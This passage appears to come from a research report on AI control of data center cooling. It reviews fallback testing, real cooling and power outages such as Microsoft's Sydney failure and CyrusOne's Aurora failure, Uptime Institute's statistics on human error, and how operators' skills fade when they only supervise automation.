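Despite these problems, an AI layer with a good local fallback may add fairly little risk. The plant ran on fixed rules before the AI was installed, and most of those controls remain. The local checks still apply, and the fast feedback loops keep running if the cloud becomes unavailable. The main new risks are bad settings that pass the checks and a handover that goes wrong.

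Staff also exercise the fallback whenever they leave AI mode, so it gets far more use than most emergency systems. Merck's plants ran without the AI about 16% of the time. In the Trane trials, daily switching meant that each site made about 45 planned returns to rule-based control.

Even 45 successful returns would not establish a very low failure rate. If each return had a 6% chance of failing, 45 attempts would still have about a 6% chance of producing no failures (0.94⁴⁵ ≈ 0.06). The switches were also planned, with the link and the AI available, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if the network failed while the AI was holding an unusual setting, or if a chiller broke down at the same time.

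### What a convincing fallback test would include

Siemens quotes a data center standard that requires controls to show "autonomous response to a failure while sustaining the critical environment". A good test of this in an AI-controlled plant would start by disconnecting the link without first preparing the software. The team would repeat the test with interruptions shorter and longer than the timeout, and with a connection that keeps dropping and returning. They would also leave the heartbeat running while the commands stop or the sensor data freezes.

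The plant's condition matters as much as the type of fault. Testing can sensibly start on a cool night at half load, but the fallback also needs to work at high load in hot weather, starting from the most unusual settings the AI is allowed to choose. Engineers could try the riskiest combinations in a digital twin first, then repeat as many as they safely can on the real plant.

At least one test should remove something the fallback relies on. The team could stop the BMS computer or freeze a PLC, as happened in Tokyo, and check that the cooling still goes to a safe state. They could also block access to the cloud login and confirm that operators can still monitor and control the plant from the site.

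During each test, the team would record the highest temperatures at the servers, how long the alarm took to reach someone, and whether every old command had cleared. Watching the plant for at least two hours seems reasonable, since Luo and colleagues allowed that long for the effects of each switch to fade. The test should then cover reconnection, including whether the AI waits for a person's approval before resuming control.

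A pass applies only to the plant as tested, so the team would need to repeat the relevant tests after replacing equipment, editing the fixed rules or widening the AI's limits. No company using AI cooling has published results from a test this thorough.

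## What have people done when cooling failed?

When cooling has failed at large data centers, staff have usually restored it, but only after hours, when many servers had already overheated or been switched off. The two most useful cases are Microsoft's failure in Sydney in 2023 and CyrusOne's near Chicago in 2025. In Sydney, a small team working on the roof could not restore cooling in time. Near Chicago, staff had most of a day, but their first attempts to fix the problem made it worse. Neither company has blamed AI control, so these cases mainly show how people cope when ordinary cooling controls and equipment fail. An AI-run plant falls back on the same kind of controls.

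### Microsoft, Sydney, August 2023

In the early evening of August 30, 2023 (08:41 UTC), lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from Microsoft's data centers in Sydney. The supply voltage dipped and chillers stopped in several buildings. Some restarted by themselves, but 13 did not, according to Microsoft's final review, which Data Center Dynamics quotes.

The failure was worst in two data halls that shared seven chillers and needed at least four running. Five were running and two were on standby. All five running chillers stopped, and only one standby started. According to Microsoft's preliminary review, reported in iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, the chillers had failed to send their pumps the signal to run. A chiller can't restart without water flowing through it. With only one chiller running, most of the servers' heat stayed in the water.

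During a Microsoft Azure outage that followed a voltage dip, three people on site were available to reset chillers. They followed the emergency operating procedure and went up to the roof to restart the machines by hand. They got there an hour after the dip, according to The Register's *Microsoft admits slim staff and broken automation contributed to Azure outage* (2023). Then they went from one data center to the next.

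The five chillers that cooled the two halls were last on the team's route. By the time the team reached them, the water was too warm, and the chillers' built-in protection against damage kept them from restarting properly. According to Microsoft's timeline, reproduced in Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours*, monitoring flagged storage and database failures at 10:30, and by 11:15 repeated attempts to stabilize the five chillers had failed.

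After nearly three hours of attempts to fix the cooling, Microsoft decided at 11:34 to shut down the remaining servers in both halls, and the on-site team did this remotely. The water then took in much less heat and cooled enough for the chillers to start. They were running again at 12:12, and the halls returned to normal temperatures by 13:30.

The servers took much longer to recover. Heat had damaged some storage hardware, and staff had to remove components and put them back one at a time to find which ones were stopping a machine from starting. An automated recovery tool slowed this work by marking some healthy machines as unhealthy. Most services were working by 22:40, more than ten hours after the chillers came back, but Microsoft didn't finish the recovery until September 3.

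### Were three people too few?

In its preliminary review, Microsoft said the night team was "insufficient to restart the chillers in a timely manner" given the size of the campus, and it temporarily increased the team from three people to seven. It also said the emergency operating procedure was slow to carry out when so many machines had failed at once.

Microsoft's final review concluded instead that three people would have been enough if they had restarted the chillers in order of heat load, starting with the buildings whose servers gave off the most heat.

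The published times make this plausible. The team reached the roof at about 09:41, and by 11:15 it had restarted eight chillers and failed to restart the last five, so each successful restart took no more than about 12 minutes on average. With one standby already running, the two halls needed three more chillers. If the team had started with the chillers for those halls, it might have had three running by about 10:17, before the first storage alarms. This rough estimate assumes the water was still cool enough at that point.

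iTnews argued that a bigger team would only have reached the same result sooner, since the chillers themselves were faulty. But the manual restarts did work on the first eight machines. The last five failed because the water had warmed up, and a second team working from the other end of the campus could have reached them earlier. So extra people would probably have helped, even if a better route would have helped as much and cost nothing.

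The headcount was also misleading. Michael Hughes, who runs Microsoft's data center operations in the Asia-Pacific region, said the three were only the people available to reset chillers, and that other operations staff were on site and in the operations center. Manual takeover depends on the smaller number, because staff who can't restart a chiller can do little on the roof.

John Booth, a data center consultant, told Data Center Dynamics that a night shift of three people is usual and that many sites rely on contractors who promise to arrive within four hours. In Sydney, a contractor who took four hours would have arrived half an hour after the chillers restarted. Booth thought the underlying mistake was in the design, and that backup generators should have taken over powering the cooling equipment when the voltage dipped.

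Hughes preferred to fix the software. He said the chillers should have restarted automatically and "you never want to deploy humans to fix problems" that software can handle. Microsoft has updated the chiller management system to prevent a repeat. It has also changed the restart order in the EOP, which matters if the updated software fails. Ron Davis of Uptime Institute said he had been through a similar incident, in which a power problem stopped the cooling and the water quickly became too warm for the chillers to start.

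### CyrusOne, Aurora, November 2025

CyrusOne's data center in Aurora, Illinois, houses the trading systems of CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. On November 26, 2025, the day before Thanksgiving, staff and contractors prepared the cooling towers for freezing weather. Operators drain towers before a freeze because ice can damage pipes and basins, but a drained tower can't remove heat.

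CyrusOne said the workers had not followed its standard procedure for draining the towers, which overloaded the cooling system, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). Carrier Management cites a confidential report, reviewed by Bloomberg, that describes the work as switching the towers to a new operating mode for cold weather. Higher temperatures then overwhelmed the plant.

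Trading on CME Group's markets halted more than 16 hours after the first warning of the cooling problem. CyrusOne first told clients about the problem at 4:19 a.m. Central time on Thanksgiving Day, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). The outage began at about 8:40 that evening, according to The Trade's *CME Group markets remain halted*. Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) report that temperatures inside the data center passed 100 °F (38 °C).

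CME said that the data center's "initial remediation attempts further exacerbated the problem" and eventually caused several chillers to fail, but it didn't describe the attempts. One possibility is a chain reaction. A chiller shuts itself down if the water returning from the cooling towers is too hot, and each chiller that stops adds to the load on the others. An operator who restarts chillers without first restoring tower capacity could lose them again.

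By 5 a.m. on November 28, engineers had restarted several chillers and brought in temporary cooling equipment, according to Rigzone's *CME Futures Outage Disrupts Trading* (2025). CyrusOne had also sent senior engineers and its chief executive to the site. Finance News Network's *CME resumes trading after data-center cooling failure halts global futures markets* reports that stock futures fully reopened at 7:30 a.m., almost 11 hours after trading halted.

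The site never lost power, and people were there from the beginning, but they seem to have lacked an accurate idea of what was wrong with the plant. This failure is more worrying than the one in Sydney because having more staff on shift or a longer ride-through time would not necessarily have fixed it.

Better automation might have prevented the outage. The building is about two decades old and lacked automation for some critical functions. Industry executives told Bloomberg that the outage shows what can happen without basic automatic temperature controls or systems that can override human mistakes. For example, a control system could have kept a tower in service when the remaining towers were too few for the load. Once the towers were empty, though, software could have done much less, because no controller, with or without AI, can make up for missing water by speeding up the fans.

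It is less clear whether outsourcing played a part. CyrusOne had hired Jones Lang LaSalle, a property services company, to run facility operations at roughly 50 North American data centers. Some CyrusOne executives had worried that this would lower service quality, and some prospective tenants went elsewhere partly because they wanted more of CyrusOne's own staff on hand in an emergency. Others thought that one contractor would bring the same methods to every site. Nothing published shows that in-house staff would have drained the towers correctly. Since the outage, CyrusOne has changed its cold-weather procedures, put more engineers on site and increased training. It has also installed extra backup cooling, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

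### Why CME stayed where it was

CME had a backup data center in the New York area, but switching to it was complex and would have disrupted trading. The exchange decided to wait because, based on the information it had, it expected a short outage.

That was a reasonable choice if cooling was going to return within an hour or two, but it turned out to be wrong. Operators who take over a failed plant therefore need to estimate how long the repair will take while they are still working out what is broken, because customers will make expensive decisions based on that estimate. Someone who has seen the plant recover from a similar failure is likely to make a better estimate.

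### Google, London, July 2022

On July 19, 2022, in extraordinary heat, several cooling systems meant to back each other up failed at once in one of Google's London data centers. The first alert came at 2:33 p.m. local time, and engineers were working on the problem 29 minutes later, according to Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022).

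Google tried to reduce the heat in steps. At 4:06 p.m., it stopped 42% of the region's preemptible virtual machines, which customers rent at a discount because Google can stop them at any time. This also freed capacity in the region's other two zones, groups of data centers meant to fail independently. It wasn't enough, and at 6:05 p.m. engineers decided to power down the affected data center. They repaired the cooling by 10:13 p.m.

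Google says the cooling failure's impact lasted 4 hours and 8 minutes, counting from when engineers turned the servers off. The repair was finished 7 hours and 40 minutes after the first alert.

Early in the incident, engineers also tried to route internal traffic away from the failing zone but accidentally routed it away from all three zones. As a result, some customers couldn't reach stored data even though copies existed in healthy buildings. Google corrected the routing about six hours after the first alert.

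Google hasn't said whether its AI was controlling the cooling at this site. If so, the AI could not have done much about several machines breaking down in extreme heat. Google promised to look for better ways to lower the heat load gradually, so it would be less likely to need a full shutdown.

### Google, the Netherlands, July 2026

Google Cloud's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the most detailed recent account, which concerns a third-party data center that Google uses in the Netherlands. At 1:24 a.m. local time on July 16, 2026, the supply voltage dropped for three milliseconds. The drop knocked the chiller controller offline, and the controller then failed to signal the chilled-water pumps to restart. The chillers still had power, but they shut down because no water was flowing through them. Construction work had taken the backup cooling system out of service.

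A very similar failure had happened at a different company in Sydney three years earlier. In both cases, a brief electrical disturbance left usable chillers idle because the pumps never received a start signal.

Staff restored cooling by switching the pumps from "auto" to "hand", which makes a pump run regardless of what the control system tells it. Turning such a switch takes seconds, but temperatures didn't start to fall until 4 hours and 19 minutes after the fault. Google doesn't say when staff reached the pumps. They may have been delayed by a power failure they were handling at the same time, since one of the two backup power systems had also failed.

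Google's engineers received a power alert within six minutes of the fault, but the alert about rising temperatures in the hall came after 80 minutes. Remote monitoring of one storage service had already reported high temperatures after eight minutes, and another team's network switches had passed 60 °C after 41 minutes. All six storage clusters had shut themselves down by the time the hall-temperature alert arrived.

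The hall reached 44 °C about two hours after the fault. Half an hour later, engineers began turning off the remaining servers, which took nearly an hour. Google now plans to set earlier warning thresholds and to automate more of the shutdown when temperatures climb quickly. The facility's staff have also added a portable uninterruptible power supply (UPS) for the chiller controllers. Controllers use far less power than chillers, so this looks like a cheap way to prevent the same failure.

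### Brookhaven, Portsmouth and Virginia

At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, a UPS failed at about 1:45 p.m. on August 29, 2025. The lab's computing staff described the outage in *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* (2025). Staff noticed the problem when the diesel generators started. All the chillers and water pumps had stopped, and the computing staff began shutting down machines to reduce the heat. Facility staff traced the fault to a blown inverter, the part of a UPS that converts battery power to alternating current. They connected the affected equipment directly to the utility supply, which allowed the chillers and pumps to restart.

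The lab had three sets of chillers and pumps, each with its own UPS, so losing one UPS should have stopped only one set. All three went down, and the staff still didn't know why when they gave their account. Operators had restored the cooling without finding the cause, which is often right in an emergency, but it meant the same failure could happen again. Because of the direct connection to the utility, any disturbance on the grid could also have cut off the computers.

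In October 2024, a power failure weakened cooling at a Google data center in Frankfurt, and Google shut down part of the zone to prevent heat damage, according to Google Cloud's *Multiple GCP services impacted in the europe-west3-c zone* (2024).

In June 2026, during record heat in Britain, chillers failed at the data center of Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth. The hospital declared a critical incident, moved some appointments and procedures, and warned visitors that the building was very hot, as ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026) reports. A hospital can't move its patients to another zone the way a cloud company moves its customers' software, so its staff had to handle much of the disruption themselves.

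In another failure, an Amazon data center in Northern Virginia overheated on May 7, 2026. Amazon put the start at 4:20 p.m. Pacific time, according to Quartz (2026), and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase couldn't process transactions for almost seven hours. The cooling didn't stabilize until 1:50 p.m. the next day, according to *AWS Outage May 2026*, a post by SingleStore, a database company that sells protection against such outages. ITPro's *The AWS outage explained* reports that Amazon said during the repair that bringing extra cooling online was taking longer than it had expected. The company hadn't explained why the cooling fell behind, according to The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia*, so it's unclear whether operators had trouble finding the fault, getting parts or restarting the plant.

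### A power failure that shows the same difficulty

Google had another failure in London on October 20, 2026. Cooling didn't cause it, but automation got in the way of a manual takeover. The site had disconnected one of its two main power feeds for repairs, and an underground cable fault then cut off the other. According to Google Cloud's *Incident Report* (2026), the generator controller detected voltage on the disconnected feed, treated it as a healthy supply and never started the generators. A backup controller was ready, but it ran the same logic and used the same sensors.

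The on-site team tried to switch to another supply through the controller, which blocked the command for the same mistaken reason. They then moved the site to a standby utility connection themselves. This restored power an hour after the cable failed, but the batteries were designed to last about five minutes.

Google has since rewritten the EOP so that staff can restart the generators or change supplies by hand before the batteries run out. The difference between five minutes and an hour suggests that this will take a lot of preparation.

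### Too little automation, broken automation or too few people?

Broken automation is the most common problem in these incidents. The chillers in Sydney and the pumps in the Netherlands should have restarted automatically, and the generators in London should have started. Automation also failed in Amazon's 2019 Tokyo incident. In each case, people eventually did by hand what the controls had failed to do. More automation would help only if it kept working through the voltage dip or sensor error that made the existing controls fail.

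Aurora is the clearest case of too little automation, though the criticism comes mostly from unnamed executives elsewhere in the industry, some of whom may compete with CyrusOne. People also made errors in preparing the towers and in their first attempts to fix them. The gap in automation was narrower in Google's two cooling failures. The company still relied on engineers to decide when to shut down most of the servers, and they took between two and a half and three and a half hours.

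Staff had a reason to wait, since turning off servers guarantees an outage, while a quick repair might avoid one. But their options get worse the longer they wait. In Sydney, the water warmed while staff waited, and the chillers could not restart because it was too warm. Agreeing in advance on a temperature at which staff must start shutting down servers would spare them from making this decision under pressure.

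Sydney is the only case in which a company blamed a shortage of staff, and Microsoft later withdrew that explanation. Understaffing may still be more common than these accounts suggest, because companies write them and may be more comfortable blaming software or a contractor than their own staffing budget. The accounts also leave out successes, since a company has no outage to explain when an operator restarts a chiller in ten minutes and no server overheats. These cases therefore can't show how often manual takeover works.

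These incidents show how much time people have needed when they couldn't restore cooling quickly. In Sydney, the halls lasted almost two hours before storage and databases began to fail, and in the Netherlands the storage clusters ran for 68 minutes. Liquid-cooled servers would have had far less time, particularly in the Netherlands, where the water stopped flowing.

### How long each step took

The times below run from the starting point given for each case, so they aren't strictly comparable. The first London alert may have come some time after the cooling began to fail, and the trouble in Aurora started before CyrusOne warned its clients. The two-minute figure for Sydney is when the chillers failed to restart, which staff may have noticed a little later.

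| Case and starting point | Detection | Hands on equipment | Load shedding | Cooling restored | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney 2023, from the voltage dip | 2 min | 1 h | 2 h 53 min | 3 h 31 min | Failed automatic restart, then a poor restart order for a small team |
| Aurora 2025, from the first warning to clients | Before the warning | Staff already on site | Not published; trading stopped at about 16 h 20 min | Partly, by about 24 h 40 min | Human error, with too little automation to catch it |
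| London 2022, from the first alert | Engineers engaged at 29 min | Not published | 1 h 33 min in part, 3 h 32 min in full | 7 h 40 min | Equipment failure in extreme heat |
| Netherlands 2026, from the voltage dip | 6 min for power, 1 h 20 min for hall temperature | Not published; at most 4 h 19 min | 2 h 35 min | 4 h 41 min | Failed chiller controller |
| Brookhaven 2025, from the UPS failure | When the generators started | Not published | Time not published | Time not published | Power failure that stopped all three sets of pumps and chillers |
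| Virginia 2026, from Amazon's stated start | Not published | Not published | Not published | About 21 h 30 min | Not published |

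## How much data center downtime does human error cause?

Much of the evidence for the common claim that human error causes about 70% of data center outages comes from Uptime Institute. Uptime counts human error as a contributing factor, which can be present alongside a primary cause such as a power fault or a broken chiller. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that power was the most common primary cause of the latest impactful outage in Uptime's 2025 survey, at 45%. Human error probably plays some part in most serious outages, but that doesn't show how many of them automation would prevent.

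### Where the 70% comes from

An early version of the claim appears in Network Computing's *Automation Not The Solution For Human Error*, where Uptime vice president Julian Kudritzki said that human error accounted for up to 70% of outages. Members had reported nearly 5,000 abnormal incidents to Uptime's confidential database, and Uptime attributed over 73% of them to human factors. Only about 500 of the incidents were full shutdowns, so the 73% figure mostly covers less serious ones.

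Later versions are vague about whose error it was. AIwire (2019) reports Uptime's estimate as about 70% due to "operator error or poor management", which could include an executive's decision years earlier to cut the maintenance budget. ITdaily's headline, *Human Errors Remain Main Cause of Data Center Power Outages*, makes a stronger claim than the article, which says that people play a direct or indirect role in 66 to 80% of serious incidents.

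Uptime's own figures vary widely. Lawrence (2021), in *Annual outage analysis 2021*, says that Uptime is "wary of citing a single number" and gives three. Van Loo (2015), in *Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations*, gives a much lower one:

| Share | What it counts | Based on | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | Incidents attributed to human factors | Incident database | Network Computing |
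| 39% | Incidents with a root cause in operations | Incident database | Van Loo |
| 63% | Failures due to human error, yearly average | Incident database | Lawrence |
| 75% | Respondents who said better management or processes could have prevented their latest downtime | 2020 survey | Lawrence |
| 42% | Respondents who had an outage due to human error in the past three years | 2021 survey | Lawrence |

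Three of these figures come from the same Uptime Institute database. The database grew over the years, but the gap between 39% and 73% is probably due more to which outages Uptime counted as human error than to any change in operators' behavior. Uptime now estimates that human error plays some role in about two-thirds of outages and is rarely the only cause.

### What the latest surveys found

Outages have become less common. The share of respondents whose organization had an impactful one in the past three years fell from 74% in 2020 to 47% in 2026. The table combines 2024 figures on causes from IT Brew (2025) with Uptime's later results, including those from the July 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues:

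| Survey answer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an impactful outage in the past three years | 53% | 50% | 47% |
| Power was the primary cause of the latest one | 54% | 45% | 56% |
| Cooling was the primary cause | 13% | 14% | 13% |
| Better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it | 80% | 87% | 89% |

Power's share of outages was only 37% in 2020. Uptime thinks the 45% in 2025 was unusually low and that 2026 may be a return to normal. Cooling's share has hardly changed since 2024, but outages overall have become rarer, so cooling outages probably have too.

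Only 85 people answered the 2026 survey's question about causes, so cooling's 13% is about 11 outages in a survey of more than 700 organizations. Most operators have therefore probably never dealt with a major cooling failure.

For its 2026 outage analysis, Uptime also asked how much human error had contributed to significant, serious or severe outages over the past three years. Of 220 respondents, 31% called it a major contributor, 30% a moderate one and 31% a minor one, which add up to the 92% that Uptime highlights. The other 8% said it hadn't contributed.

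When asked what form the errors took, 59% of 199 respondents chose failure to follow procedures and 36% chose incorrect processes or procedures. No more than a quarter chose any one of the other options, which included installation errors, too few staff and design faults. Failure to follow procedures had already risen by ten percentage points in the previous year's analysis, according to Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2025* (2025).

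### How far to trust the numbers

Survey respondents are anonymous and report on their own organizations, and nobody checks their answers. An executive may explain an outage differently from the technician who was on shift. Uptime rates the accuracy of its surveys as "fair/good" and that of public reports as "poor". It rates its incident database highest, but members share the reports in it under nondisclosure agreements.

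The samples are also small. In 2025, 87% of just 98 respondents called their outage preventable. Even with a random sample, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, so the rise from 80% could be due to chance.

The 92% and the 59% come from a survey about all kinds of IT service outages, including network and software failures. Many of the errors may have been network engineers' bad configurations rather than facility operators' mistakes with equipment such as chillers. The 59% is a share of respondents, who could each choose up to three answers, so it doesn't mean that skipped steps caused 59% of outages.

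Uptime somewhat confusingly describes the 92% as applying to each respondent's "most recent impactful outage", but the question covered any serious outages over three years. Each company gave a single answer, whether it had one outage or five.

### What counts as human error

Some errors have an immediate effect, while others go unnoticed until something else goes wrong. CNet Training, which trains data center staff, calls these active and latent errors. In its example, a site has one more UPS than it needs, but its load grows until it needs all of them. When a technician switches one off for maintenance, the whole set shuts down. The active error was not checking the load first, and the latent error was that nobody had tracked it for months or years.

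An outage like this has several causes, and removing any one of them would have prevented it. *Behind Human Error* says that investigators can always find multiple contributors to a failure, "each necessary but only jointly sufficient". If a survey asks whether human error contributed, the answer is nearly always yes, but it would often be yes for equipment or design too. This is why Uptime can report that electrical failures caused 80% of the IT load losses in its database while attributing 63% of failures to human error.

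How an outage is classified can determine whether it counts as human error. In its list of ten major outages in 2025, Uptime gives the cause of the outage at CyrusOne's data center near Chicago as a cooling failure, but describes the outage as the result of a procedural error during maintenance.

Investigators also know the outcome, so the operator's mistake looks more obvious to them than it did at the time. Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2009), a blog post about running large websites, discusses the safety researcher Richard Cook's argument that attributing an accident to one root cause is "fundamentally wrong". That may go too far for simple faults, since a blown fuse with no backup can reasonably be called the root cause.

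"Failure to follow procedures" is an especially ambiguous category because it covers both carelessness and problems with how the company runs the site. Suppose a night-shift operator has to isolate a pump, and the procedure requires a second person to confirm the valve number. The only colleague is dealing with an alarm in another building, so the operator goes ahead alone and closes the wrong valve. Investigators will correctly report that the operator didn't follow the procedure, even though the company had made it almost impossible to follow.

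Tired staff also skip steps. Van Loo describes a data center whose staff were very qualified but too few. They worked far more overtime than the 10% that Uptime advises and showed signs of fatigue. In a survey, an error by one of them could count as failure to follow procedures, insufficient staff, or both.

The procedure itself may be wrong. Digitalisation World's *Downtime costs and consequences are worsening* reports that 85% of major human-error outages came from staff not following procedures or from flaws in the procedures. These two problems need almost opposite remedies, since following a flawed procedure more closely can make things worse. In Sydney, Microsoft's team followed the emergency operating procedure, which the company later had to revise.

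Heslin (2018), in *Solving the Issue of Complex Systems Failure*, says that the industry wrongly blames front-line operators for management mistakes. This view partly reflects Uptime's business, since it sells training and reviews of how companies manage their sites. But the survey is biased in the other direction, because some respondents are the managers responsible for the procedures, and they may find it easier to report that staff ignored those procedures.

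### Would automation prevent these errors?

If people often fail to follow procedures, it makes sense to have software carry out the steps, or at least refuse dangerous commands, because software doesn't skip steps out of fatigue or impatience. This doesn't always require AI. A simple rule can prevent anyone from draining too many cooling towers at once. Uptime's respondents are shifting their investment toward automation and controls, although the improvements they credited most over the previous three years were in monitoring, electrical equipment, and processes and staffing.

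AI cooling control would prevent fewer of these errors than one might expect from the percentages, because people still install, maintain and isolate the equipment. For example, a controller that picks the ideal water temperature would not stop a contractor from closing the wrong valve.

Automation also moves some errors to the people who build and maintain it, who have to set the controller's limits, connect it to the right sensors and update it when the plant changes. A technician who closes the wrong valve usually affects one plant, but a wrong limit in shared software could affect every site that uses it. The person who set the limit may have changed jobs by the time it causes an outage, and a survey respondent might then attribute the outage to a software fault instead of human error.

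Amazon's long cloud outage in 2025 was a failure of this kind. According to BRG's *When Cyber Meets Concrete*, a record in Amazon's internet address system was empty and the automation failed to repair it, so people had to correct it by hand.

Uptime sees signs of a wider shift in its 2026 analysis, in which firmware and software faults overtook configuration and change management as the leading cause of outages in IT systems and software. The lead was only 53% to 51% among 74 respondents, a difference of about one person. Data centers also run more software than before, which is a better reason to expect such a shift.

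Heslin also draws an objection from sociologist Charles Perrow's work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Automation can help people manage a complex plant, but it can also obscure what is happening, because operators see indicators instead of the equipment itself. If an indicator is wrong, they may take a step that seems sensible but makes the emergency worse. Investigators could easily call that step human error too.

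The share of data center operators who saw a lower risk of human error as a benefit of using AI fell from 51% in 2025 to 40% in 2026, according to Donnellan and colleagues. More than 600 people responded each year, so the drop is too large to be chance. The question covered AI in general, not only cooling control.

### The outages that people prevent

Outage surveys, like companies' accounts of their own failures, leave out the outages that staff prevented. Cook (1998) argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that built-in protections stop most developing failures and that people usually stop the rest.

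*Data Center Outages, Incidents, and Industry Transparency* (Weckworth, 2014) describes such a rescue at RagingWire, the data center company where Weckworth was chief operating officer. An underground cable fault cut off a UPS feeder carrying a megawatt of load. The load moved automatically to other supplies, but heat from the fault put another two megawatts at risk, with wires approaching 200 °F (93 °C). Almost 40 of the company's electricians worked for 24 hours to build a new overhead feeder. No customer's rack lost power, so by Weckworth's definition this was an incident, not an outage.

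Van Loo gives the only public count of such cases. In Uptime's incident database, staff accounted for 42% of "saves", problems that didn't become outages, and redundant equipment for 38%. The 42% includes saves due to good maintenance and to technicians noticing problems early, so it doesn't measure how often manual takeover works in an emergency. The figures are also over a decade old and come from Uptime members, who probably run their sites better than average.

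A hypothetical example shows why it matters that the data omit outages staff prevent. Suppose 100 faults would each cause an outage if nobody intervened. Staff prevent 90 of these outages, leaving 10, but cause another 15 through their own mistakes. Human error then causes 15 of the 25 outages, or 60%.

If software that never makes mistakes of its own replaces the staff and stops 80 of the 100 faults, there will be 20 outages, fewer than before. If it stops only 70, there will be 30. The 60% figure is the same in both cases, so the owner can't use it to predict which will happen. They need to know how many faults the staff were stopping, and how many of those the software could stop.

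Few companies would remove all their operators. Software and people may catch different faults, so a site could do better with both than with either alone, if the operators keep the skills to step in.

### What data would settle it

Records of near misses would help most. For each fault, a site would note whether a person or the software detected it first, who stopped it, what would probably have happened otherwise, and whether AI was controlling the plant. It would also need to count how often staff carried out each procedure correctly, because ten mistakes would be alarming in 50 pump changeovers but might be fewer than the software would make in 50,000.

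Comparing outage rates at automated and conventional sites would be more direct, but the sites would have to match in age, size, climate, load and redundancy. In an unmatched comparison from 2017, members of Uptime Institute's network, which emphasizes procedures, were half as likely as nonmembers to report downtime in the previous year (Uptime Institute, 2023). Good procedures may be the reason, but members may also have had newer equipment and larger budgets.

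A matched study would need to be very large because serious outages are rare. Uptime's 2026 survey implies that about 4% of organizations have an outage rated significant or worse in a given year. If each organization were one site and automation halved that rate, researchers would need about 1,100 site-years of records in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For cooling failures alone, which occur at a rate of roughly 0.5% a year, they would need more than 9,000.

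Near misses are much more common. Uptime already has thousands of incident reports, many of them about near misses, but it leaves near misses out of its annual outage analysis. Weckworth thinks operators keep incidents secret because they fear competitors will use them to win customers. Uptime could avoid that problem by publishing totals without naming its members, and could start by updating Van Loo's count of saves.

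## What happens to operators' skills when they only supervise?

Operators who only supervise a cooling plant will probably keep most of their hands-on skill, because they still maintain the equipment. They are more likely to get worse at diagnosing faults and at keeping track of what the plant is doing. The evidence comes from pilots, doctors, nuclear plant crews and students in laboratories. There seems to be no published measurement of skill loss in data center operators.

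### From choosing settings to judging them

In a plant without AI, the fixed rules in the building management system (BMS) handle most routine control. Operators step in when those rules work poorly. On a humid afternoon, an operator might start another chiller before the rules would, lower a water setpoint by a degree, and watch for half an hour to see whether it helped. Over the years, they learn how quickly the plant responds and which machines perform poorly.

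Under AI control, operators do much less of this. At Google, operators set the software's safety limits, supervise it and can leave AI mode, according to Gamble and Gao. On an ordinary shift, they would mostly watch a dashboard, decide whether an alarm warrants a trip to the plant room, and judge whether an unusual setting is a good choice or a fault.

AI control changes the operator's job less than it might seem, since operators were already supervising automatic controls that followed fixed rules. But they could predict what those rules would do. For example, an operator who expects a third chiller to start after ten minutes near full load can check that expectation each time. A learned controller that compares up to 100,000 combinations of settings is much harder to predict, so operators learn less from watching it.

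### Four abilities that may fade at different rates

AI control affects hands-on equipment skills the least, because operators still isolate pumps, change over chillers and open valves in the right order whenever a machine needs maintenance. But few operators regularly practice running the whole plant by hand, such as adjusting the tower fans themselves to hold a water temperature steady, because fixed-rule controls took over that job long before AI did.

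Automation can hide the signs operators need to diagnose a fault. If one pump weakens, the software may run another faster, and the water temperature will look normal. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a similar problem on a Boeing 747 over the Pacific in the 1980s. An engine was gradually failing, but the autopilot compensated, so the crew didn't notice until it could no longer do so. The jet fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

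Operators also need to know the plant's current state, such as which machines are running, which are out for repair, and whether the water is getting warmer. Even an expert's knowledge of this goes out of date within hours. An operator who has been supervising may have to look up whether a chiller is running, which they would know if they had just started it themselves.

When deciding whether to override the AI, an operator may switch it off even though its strange choice was right, which wastes energy, or may trust it for too long. Experience doesn't help much with either mistake, because once operators switch the AI off, they can't see what its settings would have done.

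### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation can make an operator's job harder. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants. She argued that designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much of their work as possible, leaving them whatever couldn't be automated, plus the duty to watch the system and take over when it fails. Operators then face the rarest and hardest cases without the routine work that used to prepare them.

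Without practice, people lose their sense of how far to move a control and when. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot in both directions. In a cooling plant, an operator who is out of practice might speed up the tower fans, see no change because the water takes several minutes to circulate, and speed them up again, making the water too cold. Bainbridge adds that such an operator will struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections.

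Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge expected operators to remember little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Former manual operators supervised the automated plants of her day, and she reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would lack. Similarly, someone who joined one of Google's AI-controlled sites after 2018 may never have regularly chosen its settings.

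Operators need time to understand what a process is currently doing. Bainbridge says manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for it. In an emergency, an operator who has only been supervising may have to act without that understanding.

Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happened on it. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if the owner installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operators, the operators can't check each decision, only judge whether the results look acceptable.

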